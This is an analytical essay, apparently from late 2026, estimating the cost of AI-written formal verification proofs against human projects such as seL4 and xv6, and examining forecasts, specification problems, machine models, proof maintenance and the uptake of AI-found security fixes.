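The xv6 theorem is weaker than seL4's in one important way. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it. seL4's theorem rules out endless loops inside the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also haven't proved confidentiality, which means that one program can't spy on another. The seL4 team did, but in a later project whose effort isn't included in the 20.5 person-years.

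xv6 took 0.6 to 0.9 person-years of human work, which is 23 to 33 times less than seL4 and about 7 to 10 times less than the estimate for a second kernel. The lower range is fairer because the xv6 project also started with good tools.

 Those tools included Iris, an existing system for proofs about programs that run in parallel, and a ready-made mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the agents' proof in detail, helped design its intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts that together were about three times as long as the paper. Both are professors at MIT, so the result shows what leading experts can do with agents. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's October announcement, so the xv6 proof is less independent as evidence than it may seem.

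### Testing "years before, weeks now"

Anthropic's introduction contrasts the "years of expert effort" that verification used to take with what language models can do now. The cost comparison is fair only if the experts' years and the models' weeks produced roughly the same thing.

The two projects proved different properties. The seL4 team proved functional correctness, while Claude's 239 theorems mostly show that programs don't crash, so they don't establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, raised a similar point three weeks before the announcement. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, and were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had used Claude to formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but write that such a run doesn't yet answer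 the question "is this code correct?"

Nobody has recorded how much effort it would have taken to prove only the weaker property, that seL4 never crashes. The saving might have been modest, because many of the invariants, which took the most effort, would still have been necessary. For example, a kernel can crash if it follows a reference to a deleted object, so a no-crash proof also has to rule that out. The xv6 and Signal proofs also establish much more than the absence of crashes, and neither took anywhere near 20 person-years.

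Libraries are also easier to verify than kernels. A typical library in Claude's set reads one input on a single thread and returns a result, so a proof can often handle one function at a time. Human experts would have found the libraries easier too, so seL4 is a poor baseline for the cost of verifying libraries by hand. But AI's advantage isn't limited to easy programs, since it also holds for xv6, a kernel that runs on several cores with shared memory.

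People had at least as much freedom to change the code as Claude, which could patch a program when it couldn't prove the original safe. The seL4 team designed its kernel for verification and later adjusted the C code to suit the proof. xv6's programmers didn't have verification in mind, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little beyond fixing 11 bugs. If anything, the comparison therefore understates AI's advantage.

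The AI projects also relied on earlier work. Rocq and Lean took decades to develop, and DeepMind could build on existing proofs about Signal's design. Counting the work on seL4's tools but not the work on the newer ones exaggerates the saving, so Klein's figure of 6 person-years is a better baseline than the full 20.5. For someone deciding today whether to verify a program, however, only the cost from now on matters.

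Working on machine code should make the new proofs harder, but the seL4 record suggests that the extra human work is modest. Extending the C proof to the compiled program took about a tenth of the original effort, because automatic tools did most of the matching between the two. Machine-level proofs are also more tedious than deep, and tedium is less of an obstacle for an AI agent than for a person.

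The versions of the libraries that people use could cost more to verify. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most people's copies load glibc when the program starts. Claude's programs have a simpler C library built in. Even Zellic and V12's x86 proof is about a program with glibc built in rather than loaded at startup.

### The saving in money

If a person-year costs $150,000 to $400,000, including taxes and office costs, then seL4's 20.5 person-years cost $3.1 million to $8.2 million, and DeepMind's 0.4 cost about $65,000 to $175,000. The computing would have had to cost about $3 million for DeepMind's total to reach the lower figure for seL4. The assumed range for a person-year overlaps with the $139,000 to $244,000 that the seL4 papers imply.

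The two kernels allow a closer comparison. At the Fermat run's rate of 460 output tokens per line, the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof would have taken about 740 million output tokens. At list prices, these would cost $15,000 with Opus 5.5 or $37,000 with Fable 5.1. The real bill could be higher, since it would also include the text the agents read.

Low salaries make human proofs look better, so the least favourable case for AI uses $150,000 per person-year. It also uses the 6 person-years of a second kernel, the higher estimate of 0.9 for xv6, and ten times the higher token bill:

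- people alone: 6 × $150,000 = $900,000
- people with agents: 0.9 × $150,000 + $370,000 = $505,000

AI still saves 44%. With the figures most favourable to AI (20.5 person-years against 0.6, at $400,000 per person-year, and the lower token bill), it saves about 97%.

The libraries are a harder case because nobody knows how long people would have needed for the same 239 theorems. It's still possible to work out how quickly they would have had to work to match Claude's cost. If T is the token bill, s the cost of a person-year and h the human work that went into the AI project, the break-even point in person-years is

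H = h + T / s.

The higher estimate for the run is 1.3 person-years, and preparing the machine model and tools might add five, though that figure is only a guess. If s is $150,000 per person-year, a token bill of $2.4 million equals another 16 person-years, which brings H to about 22. That is a little over four weeks for each of the 239 entry points. If experts averaged less time than that per theorem, they would have cost less.

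| Assumptions | Time per theorem at which people would match Claude's cost |
|---|---|
| $0.2 million in tokens, 0.2 person-years of work, no preparation, $400,000 per person-year | less than a day |
| $2.4 million in tokens, 6.3 person-years of work, $150,000 per person-year | about 4 weeks |
| The same, at Fable 5.1 prices | about 9 weeks |
| The same as the second row, but with 3,000 attempts for 239 successes | about 40 weeks |

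For a library with 1,000 lines of its own code, Klein's estimate for a second kernel implies about 32 weeks to prove functional correctness. If proving the no-crash property takes a fifth of that work, people would need six to seven weeks. Claude would then be about a third cheaper than people in the second row of the table, but more expensive in the last two. The saving on small libraries could therefore disappear under pessimistic enough assumptions, and a low success rate would reduce it the most.

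The saving in specialists' time is more certain. Even counting five person-years of preparation, the library project took about six person-years. A team without AI that needed six and a half weeks per theorem would have taken about 34.

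## How fast the cost is falling, and forecasts for whole software collections

All these comparisons use the models and prices of autumn 2026. If AI-written proofs keep getting cheaper, a library that isn't worth verifying today may be worth verifying in a year. The October results included some measurements of how fast the cost is falling, and Theorem's forecast of the cost of verifying most of a very large software collection.

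### One model against the next

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on 36 small verification tasks. Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens to complete half of them.

Stopping at half the tasks is sensible, because a few very hard tasks can use any number of tokens and would dominate an average. But it leaves out the harder 18 tasks, which may be most like real libraries. The sample is also only 36 tasks. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, luck alone will often move its score by three in either direction, so the number of tokens it needs to reach 18 is uncertain.

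Opus 5.5 also costs less per token. A proof that takes 300 million tokens, mostly cache reads, would cost $604 with Opus 5. With 40% fewer tokens and the new prices, it would cost about $257. If the savings on the small tasks carry over to larger proofs, this single release more than halved the cost of a proof. Part of that saving comes from lower prices, which Anthropic could raise again.

A shared workspace for the agents reduced token use by 17%. If that saving is independent of the choice of model, the workspace and the change of model together cut token use in half. But a team can introduce a shared workspace only once. If progress doubles every two months, a 17% saving equals about 16 days of progress. Sharing could save more on real libraries, which may have more code in common than small tasks do.

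### Seven models in five months

Theorem looked at seven models released from May to September 2026 and found that verification speed doubled about every two months. That would be unusually fast even for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven.

These two rates measure different things, since a model can learn to finish longer tasks without getting cheaper at short ones. And if a new model proves theorems twice as fast but costs twice as much per hour, each theorem costs the same as before. A trend in speed therefore supports a forecast of falling dollar costs only if the price of an hour's work stays about the same.

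The bigger problem is the short period. Suppose the first and last models came out four months apart and the last was four times as fast, which is exactly two doublings. Now extend the trend by 16 months. That is four times as long, so the ratio has to be raised to the fourth power:

4⁴ = 256.

If the tests slightly overstated the last model's performance and the true ratio was 3, the result is 3⁴ = 81, but if the ratio was 5, it is 5⁴ = 625. A modest error in measuring two models therefore changes the forecast almost eightfold, even if the trend continues perfectly.

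It may not continue, because some kinds of improvement run out. Let c be the cost of one attempt at a proof and p the chance that it succeeds. If an agent keeps trying until it succeeds and the attempts are independent, the average cost of a finished proof is

c / p.

When a model goes from succeeding 1% of the time to 50%, the cost of each success falls by a factor of 50. After that, even a perfect model can only halve it. The cost therefore falls very steeply while models are just becoming able to do a task, and May to September 2026 may have been such a period for proofs about software.

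There is also a limit to how few tokens a proof can use. If a 256-fold improvement came entirely from using fewer tokens, a proof that takes 300 million tokens now would take about 1.2 million. Claude's typical proof has about 600,000 lines, so that would leave about two tokens per line. To keep up the pace for 16 months, proofs would have to get shorter, agents would have to reuse far more proofs, or tokens would have to get much cheaper. These changes could also combine. If tokens fell to a fifth of their price, each new proof took a fifth as many tokens, reuse cut the work to a fifth and the success rate doubled, the total improvement would be 250-fold.

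### Where AI stood in 2025

Older evidence covers a longer period but is less precise. CLEVER, an academic benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can write programs in Lean and prove them correct. According to its abstract, reproduced in the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, several methods based on the best models of the time, including agents, "all struggle to achieve full verification".

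VERINA, another benchmark, appeared about the same time. Both were meant to fix weaknesses in an earlier benchmark, especially incomplete specifications. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

About sixteen months later, Claude was finishing proofs about programs with 18,000 machine instructions. That is strong evidence of rapid progress, and it doesn't depend on which seven models Theorem chose. But it can't confirm a doubling time, because CLEVER measured how often models succeeded, and nobody has published what Claude's proofs would have cost with 2025 models, which might not have finished them at any price.

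In February 2026, Theorem's *lf-lean* reported a verified translation of the Rocq textbook *Logical Foundations* into Lean. AI translated all 1,276 of the book's statements with about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimated that translating them by hand would have taken about 2.75 person-years, or 350 times as much work.

The human work was so small because people defined only once what counts as a correct translation, and a program then generated the exact requirement for each of the 1,276 statements. The specification work is therefore about the same for ten statements as for ten thousand. This method suits translation, where the original text already determines what the result should mean, and fuzz tests, which come with an expected outcome. It's much less useful for a new program that has no original to compare it with.

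Theorem placed the result on a graph by METR, an organisation that measures AI progress by how long tasks take people, and concluded that verified software engineering is advancing faster than expected. That placement is debatable, because 2.75 person-years spread over 1,276 statements averages only about half a working day each. Completing many half-day jobs doesn't show that a model could complete one job lasting nearly three years, in which an early mistake might ruin everything after it. The 350-fold figure also leaves out the cost of computing and relies on an estimate of the manual work, which nobody actually did.

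### OpenSSL at $14 per package

Theorem's October forecast is about Nix, a system for building and installing software. The Nix collection has more than 100,000 packages, each a program or library with exact instructions for building it. The instructions list the other packages each one needs, so a computer can work out how much software depends on any library.

OpenSSL, one of the most widely used packages, handles encryption for many web servers and other programs. Theorem estimates that verifying it would cost about $220,000. Split among the nearly 16,000 packages that depend on it, that is about $14 each, not including the cost of verifying each package's own code.

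The $220,000 forecast for OpenSSL looks plausible next to the estimates for the 123 libraries. Claude's typical proof covered 18,000 instructions and probably cost between $429 and $10,000, or 2 to 56 cents per instruction. If OpenSSL compiles to about a million instructions, which is a rough guess, the same rates give $24,000 to $560,000. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on much further progress, provided that a large library costs no more per instruction than a small one.

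Doing this by hand would have been impractical. Kleppmann calculates that verifying seL4 took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, verifying OpenSSL, which has very roughly half a million lines, would take about 1,000 person-years. However, seL4's proof established functional correctness, and proving only that OpenSSL doesn't crash would take less work.

The forecast relies at least as much on proof reuse as on better models. If each of the 16,000 dependent packages needed its own $220,000 proof about all of OpenSSL, the total would be about $3.5 billion. Most programs call only part of the library, but even a tenth of the work for each would cost $350 million.

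Nobody can reuse Claude's proofs about fuzz tests in this way as they stand, because each covers one complete program. To cover 16,000 programs, a proof has to be about the library alone. For each function that other programs can call, it would have to show roughly that if the caller meets condition A, the function ends normally and leaves the memory in state B. Verifying a program that uses OpenSSL then means proving that the program meets condition A at every call.

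A reusable proof takes extra work because somebody has to write down condition A, and every program that calls the function has to satisfy it. For cJSON's reading function, condition A would require the text to end with a zero byte, which the fuzz test checks for itself. OpenSSL offers thousands of functions, many with more complicated conditions.

### Ninety-five per cent of the machine code

Theorem forecasts that about $134 million would be enough to cover 95% of the whole collection's machine code by the end of 2027. The collection has more than 100,000 packages, so the average would be at most about $1,340 per package.

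Because the percentage is of machine code, large programs count for more than small ones. Web browsers and compilers may count for as much as thousands of little tools, so nobody could reach 95% by verifying only the easy packages and leaving out the big ones. Reaching 95% would also require extending the machine model to cover browsers' many threads and libraries that load at run time, however much money was available.

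Large programs may also cost more per line. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* favours programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, and describes making verification feasible for programs of over a million lines as a high-risk bet on drastic advances in AI. If effort grows in proportion to size, a program of a million lines takes five times as much effort as one of 200,000. If it grows with the square of the size, as Klein and colleagues suggested it might, the larger program takes 25 times as much. The xv6 and Signal proofs don't show which is right, because neither involves a program anywhere near a million lines long.

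Human work would add to the cost. Even one hour on each of 100,000 packages would take about 54 person-years, or $8 million to $22 million at $150,000 to $400,000 per person-year. A method like the one Theorem used for the textbook could avoid much of this work if the property is as simple as "the program doesn't crash". Stronger properties would bring back the specification bottleneck that Tolmach and Klaus describe.

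Theorem has a commercial interest in the forecast, and it is a very small company to be planning on this scale. According to VentureBeat, it had four employees when it raised its $6 million. The Nix project would cost about 22 times that amount.

### What $134 million would have to buy

How much does the forecast rely on the two-month doubling? A simple model gives an idea. Suppose a buyer spends r dollars a year for t years, and the amount of verification that a dollar buys doubles every T years. A dollar spent after s years then buys 2^(s/T) times as much as a dollar today. Adding up the spending over the whole period gives the value of the work at today's prices:

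W = r × T / ln 2 × (2^(t/T) − 1).

At $100 million a year, $134 million lasts about 16 months. If the amount of verification a dollar buys doubles every two months, that money would buy work that would cost about $6.3 billion today. The last $34 million would buy 76% of that work, so most of the verification would be done at prices lower than any seen so far.

The $6.3 billion isn't Theorem's own figure, and it depends on when the money is spent. Spending the $134 million evenly from the day of the announcement to the end of 2027 would buy work that would cost about $3.8 billion at today's prices. Spending it all on the last day of 2027 would buy about $19 billion worth.

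The next table takes $6.3 billion as the size of the job and varies the doubling time. A patient buyer spends $100 million a year until the job is done, while a buyer with a deadline spends as much as it takes to finish in 16 months.

| Doubling time | Patient buyer pays | Patient buyer finishes after | Buyer with a 16-month deadline pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $134 million | 16 months | $134 million |
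| 3 months | $186 million | 22 months | $585 million |
| 4 months | $235 million | 28 months | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | $323 million | 39 months | $2.2 billion |
| 12 months | $548 million | 5½ years | $3.8 billion |
| No improvement | $6.3 billion | 63 years | $6.3 billion |

The forecast cost is less sensitive to the doubling time than the forecast date is. If the doubling time is four months, the rate Anthropic gives for the length of tasks, a buyer who is willing to wait would pay less than twice as much as forecast but finish a year later. A buyer who insisted on finishing by the end of 2027 would pay almost nine times as much as forecast.

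The patient buyer doesn't need the improvement to last forever. If the two-month doubling continued for a year and then stopped, the buyer would pay about $175 million. If it stopped after six months, the work would cost about $820 million and take eight years. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether the trend continues until late 2027, and five months of data are weak evidence of whether it will.

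A rapidly falling price is also a reason to delay verification. If the cost of a proof halves every two months, a library's owner who waits half a year pays an eighth as much. But the library stays unverified in the meantime, so waiting makes sense for a program that few attackers care about, but much less sense for OpenSSL.

### Against $500 billion a year in cybercrime

One estimate puts the cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year. At the forecast cost of $134 million, the project would pay for itself within a year if it prevented 0.027% of those losses. At $1.2 billion, it would have to prevent 0.24%.

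Nobody knows what share of cybercrime proofs would prevent, and it could be very small. Much cybercrime needs no software bug, because criminals trick people into sending money or giving away their passwords. When criminals use a bug, it may be one that a no-crash proof doesn't rule out, such as a bug that makes a website show one customer's records to another. The bug may also be in software outside the Nix collection, or the victim may still be running an unverified version. Attackers who can't use one method will often try another.

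These limits multiply. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of losses start with a software bug, that half of those bugs are of a kind the proofs rule out, and that 20% of those are in packages that Nix includes. Suppose also that 10% of potential victims run the verified versions, and that half of the blocked attackers give up. The share prevented is then

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005,

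or 0.05%. That is worth $250 million a year, enough to cover $134 million but nowhere near $1.2 billion in the first year. All five percentages are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of three could reverse the answer. The comparison with $500 billion shows that verification could be a bargain for society, but it can't show that it would be.

It also leaves open who would pay. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs to eliminate them. He suggests this is partly because users, rather than developers, bear most of the cost of bugs. OpenSSL is an extreme case, because its maintainers would get little of the benefit from a $220,000 proof. The owners of nearly 16,000 packages could each easily pay $14, but each gets the same benefit without paying as long as somebody else does. A government, a foundation or a few large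 companies would probably have to pay.

### A prediction from December 2025

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that verification would become "vastly cheaper" and go mainstream in the foreseeable future, but unlike Theorem, he gave no amount or date. At the time, specialists still had to guide the models, and he made a "wild guess" that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years.

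The prediction has held up well so far on cost and automation. Less than a year later, Claude proved 239 theorems about existing software with little human work on each. Experts still planned the xv6 proof in detail, so verification isn't yet fully automated for every kind of program.

It is less clear whether verification has gone mainstream. Keles wrote in November 2026 that it has, and that the past year makes this hard to dispute. The evidence includes a surge in verification start-ups, public interest from people who lead major programming tools, and early commercial work on C programs and hardware designs. Keles also observes that people have moved from asking how to prove something to asking what they still can't prove.

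This is good evidence that verification has become a mainstream topic. Showing that it has become a mainstream practice would take other evidence, such as the share of new software releases that come with a proof, because start-ups and public enthusiasm can grow long before ordinary projects change how they work. Kleppmann expected such a delay, writing that the limiting factor would soon be the culture change needed for people to realise that the technology had become practical.

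The cost trend will be easier to test than the change of culture. Somebody could take a fixed set of theorems from the October run and have new models prove them from scratch every few months, recording the total cost, including failed attempts. A proof that cost $10,000 in October 2026 should cost about $1,250 in April 2027 if the cost halves every two months, and about $3,500 if it halves every four.

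## The human work that remains: specifications, machine models and upkeep

Forecasts of falling costs are about writing proofs. If proof writing makes up 80% of the cost of a verification project and becomes a hundred times cheaper, the project still costs 20.8% of what it did before, so the total cost falls less than fivefold. Most of the remaining cost is human work: deciding what to prove, describing the machine, keeping proofs valid as the code changes, and getting busy maintainers to accept the fixes.

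### Specifications that nobody has written

Claude's specifications for the 123 libraries took almost no work because they came from existing fuzz tests. Most of what people want from software isn't already written down as tests. For example, a payroll program should deduct the right tax for someone who changes jobs mid-month, but the rule for that may be in the tax code, in the program itself, or in the memory of a programmer who has retired. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes this problem for COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use. COBOL code is notoriously hard to understand, and the people who wrote it may have left long ago. The language also has no single precise definition, because every vendor added its own extensions. Researchers who tried to define it mathematically in the 1990s admitted that their definition applied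 to only 40% of the language.

Small pieces of code also require decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Somebody has to choose which property to prove, such as memory safety, that items leave the queue in the order they entered, or that one stalled thread can't hold up all the others. Somebody also has to decide whether a request for memory can fail. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get cheaper, these decisions become the bottleneck. Their company sells help with them, but much of their evidence comes from other people's research.

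It is also hard to know when a specification is complete. Valim (2026), in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, lists three properties that a sorting program should have:

- each element of the output is no larger than the next
- every element of the input appears in the output the same number of times, and nothing else does
- sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once

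A program that always returns an empty list has the first and third of these properties, so only the second rules it out. For a list of whole numbers, the first two properties determine the right answer, so the third is redundant. This is easy to work out for sorting, but for a payroll program with 200 rules, it would be very hard to tell which rules are redundant and whether one is missing.

An incomplete specification can still be useful. Valim's tool, Lynx, translates properties of Erlang and Elixir programs into Lean. Valim used it to prove that writing data as JSON with Erlang's standard code and reading it back returns the original data. Many projects could begin with a few properties like this that are easy to state.

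### A valid proof of a false claim

Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave AI models false mathematical claims to translate into Lean. One was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the right answer is 45. A model called Kimina translated the claim like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
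```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so this theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it. The theorem would also be true with a million in place of 51. In the original claim, x is about 1.465, which isn't a natural number.

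The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the theorem is that a program reads every well-formed file correctly, and each file begins with a 4-byte field giving its length. One line of the definition of "well-formed" requires this length to equal n, the total number of bytes, but another requires it to equal n − 4, the number of bytes after the field. No file can satisfy both lines, so a model could prove the theorem even if the program crashed on every file.

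An easy safeguard is to require a proof that at least one real file satisfies the definition. This would catch the contradiction, but not a definition that wrongly excludes half of all valid files. Claude's no-crash theorems are less exposed to such mistakes because they assume only that the input is under 64 MB.

People make mistakes in specifications too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

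### Can AI write the specifications as well?

Some of the evidence is discouraging. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original, so about a third of the statements Lean accepted were wrong. In another study, language models wrote specifications for Verus, and the models that checked them missed a quarter of the faulty ones. If both error rates applied to one project, about 8% of the statements would be wrong and still pass review, or about 80 in a project with 1,000 statements.

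These error rates could fall quickly, because lists of what AI can't do have gone out of date within months. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on eight pieces of cryptographic code. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph completed two of the theorems, both simple bounds on the result of one function. People still had to find the loop invariants, choose the specifications and decide what to assume about outside code. By October, Claude was proving theorems about whole compiled programs, which are full of loops, so people no longer have to find the invariants. They still have to choose the specifications, because the code alone doesn't show what its owner wants.

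AI can still save much of the work of writing specifications down, as it did for Signal. Reviewing a draft is usually faster than writing one, though a reviewer can miss an assumption that looks harmless, such as the ℕ in Kimina's theorem.

### Arm, x86, threads and shared libraries

Projects can share machine models more easily than specifications, and basic models now exist for RISC-V, ARM and x86. DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines include its ARM model. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read them all in 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

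Threads make a model much harder to write. Here are two threads that share their memory:

```
Thread 1:                Thread 2:
  data = 42                if ready == 1:
  ready = 1                    print data
```

Both variables start at 0. Thread 1 stores 42 and then signals that it is ready. On an x86 processor, if thread 2 sees the signal, it also sees the 42 (assuming the compiler keeps the instructions in this order). ARM and RISC-V processors may let thread 2 see the signal before the 42, so that it prints 0. A model that runs all instructions one at a time, in order, would allow a proof that the program never prints 0, which would be false for a real ARM chip.

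A proof also can't go through every interleaving of threads one by one. Two threads with ten instructions each can run in 184,756 orders. People instead look for an invariant about the shared data that every instruction preserves. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that the multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified because good frameworks for this are missing. The xv6 proof has since covered a kernel running on eight cores, and later projects may be able to reuse its framework.

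Dynamic linking causes a different problem because the program's own file doesn't contain the code of the libraries it loads at startup. The proof therefore has to cover instructions that may differ from one computer to the next. If a program uses five libraries and each has four versions in common use, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. Contracts for the libraries, like the one a reusable OpenSSL proof would need, reduce the work to one proof for each of the 20 library versions that it meets its contract, and one proof that the program works with any versions that do. Somebody also has to verify or trust the loader, which finds the libraries and connects them to the program.

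### Who reviews a model written by an AI?

AI agents have already drafted a large model of existing software. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line. The project tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to approve the copy. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed this review, and the project had 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

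So AI can produce a model of this size, and the bug reports suggest that the copies follow the original closely. How well the tests protect against mistakes depends on how rare the mistakes are. If a copy is wrong on a fraction q of random inputs, the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A set of 30,000 random tests has about a 5% chance of missing a mistake that affects one input in 10,000, and a 97% chance of missing one that affects one in a million. Well-chosen tests do better, but Andrews and Zhang point out that bugs occur in unusual cases, and errors in the model would too. The second agent may catch some of these errors by reading the code, but it may misunderstand the same things as the first agent if both are the same kind of AI model.

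An AI's model of a program can be poor if it isn't tested against the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark called SysMoBench, in which researchers asked Claude to model the part of the database etcd that keeps several servers in agreement. etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the model from the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. On the benchmark, the leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

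Tolmach and Klaus prefer to translate code into the proof assistant's language with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. Correcting a mistake in one rule then corrects every translation that used the rule. When an AI translates the code, a correction usually repairs only one function, and the same mistake may remain in many others. Anthropic and Theorem didn't need an AI to translate the libraries, because their theorems are about the compiled instructions.

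### Where verified cryptography still had bugs

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, has published a frank account of what went wrong in its libraries. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) covers nine years of HACL*, a library from Project Everest that Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate its 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified F*. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the library to different kinds of computer.

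Those 1,800 lines are about 1.3% of the code, but users most often found bugs there. Some involved the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number. One machine stores 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, since 1 × 256 + 2 = 258, while another stores the 2 first. Code that assumes the wrong order reads the number as 513. The team's automatic tests didn't run on all the machines people used, so users found these bugs first.

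Twice, the mistake was in the specification. The code matched the faulty specification, so the team had to change the code and the proofs as well.

Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, had two recent bugs, both outside its proofs. One was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Bhargavan introduced the other in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction, and didn't notice it because modern ARM machines never ran that code. Nobody has found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, which is good evidence for the proofs, though libcrux is young and Cryspen has a commercial interest in verified code.

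A proof about a whole compiled program, like Claude's, would also cover wrappers and connecting code, which is a benefit of such long proofs. But the proof would apply only to the machine it models. A proof for a modern ARM chip would have missed the bug in the substitute code, just as Bhargavan's tests did.

Compilers can also undo a protection in the source code. Code that handles a secret key should take the same time whatever the key is, because an attacker who can measure small timing differences may be able to work out the key. Programmers avoid instructions that branch on the key, but an optimizing compiler may put such a branch back in. Cryspen uses careful coding to make this less likely and doesn't claim to have proved that it never happens. A proof that a program doesn't crash wouldn't rule out the problem either.

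### What a new compiler does to an old proof

Cryspen reruns its proofs on every proposed change and accepts the change only if all the code passes. Proofs about compiled programs would also need to be rerun after every compiler update.

In the RISC-V version of the array loop, the processor adds an index i to the array's starting address. A newer version of the compiler might drop the index and move an address p directly from the start of the array to its end:

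```
loop:  beq   a0, a1, done    # if p = end, go to done
       lbu   t1, 0(a0)       # read the byte at address p
       addi  a0, a0, 1       # p = p + 1
       j     loop            # go back to the top
done:
```

The loop reads the same cells as before, but the old invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ n, refers to an index that no longer exists. The new invariant is start ≤ p ≤ start + n, and the proof must also show that start + n doesn't wrap past 2^64. The idea behind the proof is the same, so a model should be able to adapt it, but a program with 18,000 instructions may need hundreds of such repairs after one compiler update.

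Proof tools change as well. Klaus and colleagues report that the tools in their project depended on different versions of Lean, which made the tools harder to use together. If a team leaves its proofs alone for two years, the current version of the proof assistant may reject them.

AI caps the computing cost of repairs, because a team can have a model write a new proof from scratch if the theorem is still true. For seL4, starting again would have taken person-years. At the estimated $429 to $10,000 per proof of an entry point, a library with four releases a year would pay about $1,700 to $40,000 a year for fresh proofs of each entry point. If repairing an old proof takes a tenth of the work, the annual cost falls to between $170 and $4,000.

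The evidence that a tenth is realistic is encouraging but mostly anecdotal. Spiwack and Sergey both had agents that repaired broken proofs, but neither reports the cost per change. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also predicts that AI will help update proofs, but it includes no measurements. The seL4 team's repairs took anywhere from days to years, so a few successful repairs are weak evidence of the average cost.

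The seL4 record could provide a good test. Researchers could give a model the old proof and one of the changes the team later made, then compare the computing cost with the known human effort. They would have to make sure the repaired proof wasn't in the model's training data, since seL4's proofs are public. Repairing Claude's library proofs for the next release of each library would avoid most of this problem.

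People will still have to do some of the upkeep even if repairing proofs costs little. When a proof fails after a change, somebody may have to decide whether the new code has a bug or the specification is out of date. If a new proof would take days, users may have to install an urgent security fix before anyone has verified it.

### Who pays for the experts?

Companies can pay for the upkeep of their own software, but many important programs have no owner with both the money and a reason to spend it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that philanthropic organisations should fund the work on such programs. These include basic open-source software and commercial products whose makers have too little incentive to secure them, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals.

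It recommends spending the money mainly on people. One proposal is an international fellowship to train many verification experts quickly, and another aim is to increase the number of systems each expert can secure. This fits the cost estimates for AI-written proofs, in which experts' time can cost more than the computing.

Funding the first proof doesn't ensure that a project will maintain it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that many developers will struggle to understand or modify verified code that someone else wrote. Firefox was slower to adopt HACL* partly because the generated code didn't match the project's style. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few people use it. Its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so programs would have to be rewritten to switch. Verifying existing libraries, as Claude did, avoids this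 rewriting because programs can keep calling the same functions.

### Thousands of reports waiting for a fix

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with AI, shows how fast maintainers might accept Claude's patches. It started in April 2026 and keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. The ledger includes CVE-2026-56132, the libexpat bug that Claude's verification work also found, so the two efforts compete for the same maintainers' time.

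The best-known review of the ledger is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, just 15 more than eight weeks earlier. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's count of the rest: 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

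The real number of fixes is higher. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws on its dashboard for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that the 217 include only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported.

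Other programmes have had more of their reports fixed:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by ledger status | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| Anthropic, by released fixes | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
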